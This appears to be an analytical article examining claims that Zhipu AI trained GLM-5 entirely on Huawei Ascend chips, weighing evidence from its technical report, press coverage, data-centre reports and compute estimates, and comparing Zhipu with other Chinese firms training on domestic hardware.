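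The GLM-5 article on Hugging Face makes the much stronger claim, citing Reuters, that Zhipu trained the model entirely on Ascend chips, using MindSpore and no Nvidia hardware. Reuters's story on the release doesn't mention MindSpore or describe the training hardware, and it lists four chipmakers instead of one. The details missing from the Reuters story all match the January announcement of GLM-Image, so someone probably confused the two models. The Hugging Face article says Zhipu hadn't confirmed the claim, but its conclusion presents GLM-5 as an achievement "on domestic Chinese hardware".

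*Zhipu AI's GLM-5 Becomes the First Frontier Model*, an AI-written Machine Herald article, makes the claim in its headline. The opening paragraph attributes it to Zhipu, but the section on training attributes it to two other websites, WinBuzzer and DigitalApplied. Near the end, the article says that nobody had independently verified it.

### What the technical report shows about the hardware

Zhipu's technical report describes its training infrastructure but doesn't identify the chips. Its reference to "GPU memory" is only weak evidence against Chinese chips, because Zhipu also uses "GPU" for Chinese accelerators, including Ascend.

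At least some of Zhipu's reinforcement learning experiments with GLM-5 ran on chips other than Ascend, most likely Nvidia's, because they used CUDA code, which doesn't run on Ascend. GLM-5 saves computation by having each token draw on only the most relevant earlier tokens, and Zhipu tried several versions of the operator that selects them. With versions whose selections could vary between identical runs, including one written in CUDA, the model's performance collapsed after a few training steps. Zhipu switched to a PyTorch operator that was slower but consistent.

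Zhipu also used 8-bit floating-point numbers when the model generated answers for scoring, to reduce waiting time. The Ascend 910B and 910C have no hardware for this format. Together, these details make it almost certain that Zhipu did not train GLM-5 "entirely" on Ascend. They don't show which chips Zhipu used for pre-training, and it may have used Ascend for part of the work.

Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to chips from seven Chinese makers: Huawei, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. The chapter on this work covers only inference. Its main example is Huawei's Atlas 800T A3, one generation newer than the server used for GLM-Image. Huawei sells the A3 as a training server, which may have added to the confusion.

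At 2 bytes per parameter, GLM-5 needs 1,488 GB, more than the 1,024 GB in the 910C servers that the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute described. Zhipu fitted the model onto one server by storing the experts' parameters in 4 bits each and most of the rest in 8 bits. This takes somewhat more than the 372 GB the model would need with 4 bits throughout. Training at the standard 16 bytes per parameter would take 11.9 TB, or 12 such servers, not counting activations. Zhipu's optimiser, Muon, needs less memory than Adam, but training would still have required several servers.

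The engineers also merged 13 small operators into one and wrote new attention kernels for Ascend. Zhipu reports that one Chinese server's performance was then "comparable to dual-GPU international clusters" and that the cost of handling long sequences was halved. It gives no figure in tokens per second. "Dual-GPU" is also unclear, but it can hardly mean two ordinary GPUs, since the article on Hugging Face lists eight Nvidia H200s as the minimum for running the model in 8-bit form.

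Hardware did influence the model's design. Zhipu judged that the number of attention heads in an earlier DeepSeek model suited Nvidia's H800 but not other chips, so it used a third fewer heads and made each one larger. This reduces the computation needed to generate text but leaves training computation unchanged, so the change was also aimed at inference.

### The data centre and the later models

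Zhipu's use of Chinese chips grew quickly during the year, but the reports contain few technical details:

| Month in 2026 | Step | Reported use of the chips | Chipmaker named by Zhipu | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | GLM-5 | Inference | Seven, including Huawei | Only a vague comparison |
| July | Data centre of about 1 GW | Training and inference, as a plan | None | None |
| August | More than 50,000 chips added | Inference | None | None |
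| August | GLM-5.3-Flash on more than 100,000 chips | Inference | None | Only a comparison with Nvidia |
| November | GLM-5.4 | Not disclosed | None | 70 to 80 tokens per second, on unspecified chips |

The July reports on Zhipu's data centre are the only ones in the table that mention training. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg story, says the site is meant to support the training and development of Zhipu's leading models. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) cites unnamed people who said Zhipu would use the site to train and deploy GLM models. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Chang's request for comment. Neither article describes a completed training run.

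Only part of the centre was operating in July. Huawei's newer Atlas 650E server uses about 1.8 kW per chip. At that rate, not counting cooling, 100,000 chips would use less than a fifth of 1 GW, which could power around 550,000. The 1 GW figure is therefore more likely to be the site's full electrical capacity than the power its chips were using.

Zhipu also had several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), a longer Chinese summary of the Bloomberg story. The summary doesn't say who made the chips. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, states in the headline that the clusters contain no Nvidia chips.

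In the same month, Zhipu completed its purchase of XCore Sigma, a company spun off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. XCore Sigma develops compilers, runtimes and inference engines that help customers get more work out of chips from different makers. Chang links the purchase mainly to cheaper inference and faster deployment.

TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that Zhipu activated 50,000 chips in August to meet growing demand for inference. Its model service had gained about 2 million registered users since early July.

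Two weeks later, Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model with 300 billion parameters. Zhipu wrote in its technical documentation that its inference service ran on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, with efficiency and cost per token comparable to those of conventional Nvidia GPUs, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), an article from the Chinese state news site China.org.cn. LatePost thought the chips might come from Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, but Zhipu had not confirmed this.

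The quoted passage doesn't specify which Nvidia chips Zhipu used for the comparison. Similar cost doesn't imply similar speed, since a slower chip can match a faster one on cost if it is cheap enough. Before the release, users had processed more than 60 trillion tokens with the model under the false name Ox Alpha. The article doesn't give the length of this test or the number of chips used, so outsiders can't calculate the throughput per chip.

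**GLM-5.4.** 罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, reported the release on 23 November and described GLM-5.4 as Zhipu's first flagship with a "Loop Transformer" design. Such a model runs each token through the same group of layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters, so it saves memory but not training time. If every layer ran twice, training would take about twice as many operations per token. The design would suit accelerators with little memory, but would be useful on Nvidia chips too.

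TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that Zhipu had not published a full technical introduction when it first made GLM-5.4 available. The speed in the table comes from a market summary, 中财网's *GLM-5.4智能跃升驱动国产算力芯片需求爆发* (2026). That speed is probably how fast one user receives text, not how much work one chip does. The summary also predicts more sales for the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon and Hygon, but this forecast doesn't show that Zhipu used their chips for GLM-5.4.

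Zhipu does not appear to have released a successor to GLM-Image by early December 2026. GLM-5.4 can interpret pictures, but that is a different task from generating them. Zhipu is also not known to have said that it pre-trained any later GLM language model on Ascend. The missing image model is weak evidence about the hardware, because Zhipu may have focused on coding models, which it sells by subscription. The lack of a statement about language models is stronger evidence, since Zhipu released several of them during the year.

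### Pre-training on Chinese chips in June and December

Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, a June 2026 article in the South China Morning Post, that Chinese chips were widely used for inference but that "none of China's top models are known to have been pre-trained" on them. The article's keywords include GLM-Image, so Shen almost certainly knew about it and did not count it as a top model, which is reasonable given its size and specialised task.

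By December, the judgement was out of date for large models in general. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, list three counterexamples in the state-run Global Times:

- Meituan completed the full training of LongCat-2.0 in June on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators.
- ByteDance confirmed that it had pre-trained its open Seed-OSS language models on Chinese chips.
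- China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, which media reports say it trained from start to finish on Ascend with MindSpore.

The Global Times has an interest in presenting Chinese technology favourably, and the article doesn't say who made Meituan's or ByteDance's chips. But ByteDance's confirmation and China Telecom's detailed earlier reports are strong evidence that at least one Chinese company had pre-trained a large model on domestic hardware.

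Whether Shen's narrower claim still held depends on which models count as top models. Her article's keywords include LongCat-2.0-Preview, so she probably knew of Meituan's model and either ranked it lower or lacked confirmation of its pre-training. Alibaba may be a clearer exception. TechNode reported in a 20 November headline that the company was using its own chips to train the next generation of Qwen.

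The June judgement still held for Zhipu. Chi and Xu don't include the company among their examples of training on Chinese chips, even though by then it was running one of the largest known inference services on those chips.

### Why Zhipu used Chinese chips mainly for inference

Zhipu may have had too few Chinese chips to set any aside for a long training run, or it may have found the chips or their software poorly suited to training.

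There is good evidence of a shortage of computing power. Zhipu restricted sales of its coding subscription until the end of July, then reopened them at a higher price. In November, 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) described a lack of computing power as a problem for Chinese model developers generally. Chi and Xu report that Yan Junjie, founder of Zhipu's competitor MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

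But a shortage doesn't explain why Zhipu used the chips it had for inference. Repeating GLM-5's training on one cluster of 10,000 Ascend chips would take about 90 days with 910B3s or 35 days with 910Cs, at the 30% utilisation Huawei reached with Pangu Ultra MoE after tuning. If Zhipu's clusters contained chips like these, it had enough by July for such a run.

Such a run would have been expensive, because the same chips could have served paying customers. Chi and Xu report that one Ascend card running DeepSeek's models brought in about 118 yuan per hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, 10,000 cards would earn roughly 1 billion yuan in 35 days, almost a third of what Zhipu spent on research and development in 2025. This estimate is generous for Zhipu because it assumes constant demand and DeepSeek's efficiency. The article also doesn't specify which Ascend model the card was.

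Whether Zhipu should use Ascend chips for inference depends on how they compare with Nvidia chips at both training and inference. Lost revenue alone doesn't favour Ascend for inference, because Nvidia chips can serve customers too. Suppose one Nvidia chip can replace four Ascend chips in training but only two in inference. Moving an Nvidia chip from training to inference would free two Ascend chips, but Zhipu would need four to replace the lost training capacity. It would therefore do better to keep its Nvidia chips for training, even if Ascend could do that work reliably.

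There is some evidence that Ascend's disadvantage is larger in training than in inference. After its failed Ascend run, DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia for training but not for inference. According to Chi and Xu, China Telecom and Huawei had to adapt their model's design to Ascend's relatively weak vector performance. This and other changes raised training throughput by 15% to 30%. Zhipu would have to do similar work for each new design, and GLM-5.4's looped layers were new to its flagship models.

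China Telecom's models show that Ascend can handle large training runs. Zhipu's silence doesn't prove that it avoided Chinese chips for training, since it might have used them for part of a run or kept quiet for commercial reasons. But it publicised both the training of GLM-Image and the 100,000 chips behind GLM-5.3-Flash, and pre-training a flagship model on Chinese hardware would have been bigger news than either. Zhipu most likely did the bulk of its flagship pre-training on other chips, because a shortage forced it to use each type of chip where it lost the least.

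Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, should be a better test. 吕 (2026) reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that management planned to release it in December with about 3 trillion parameters, roughly four times as many as GLM-5. It would be one of the first flagships Zhipu could have trained largely in the new data centre.
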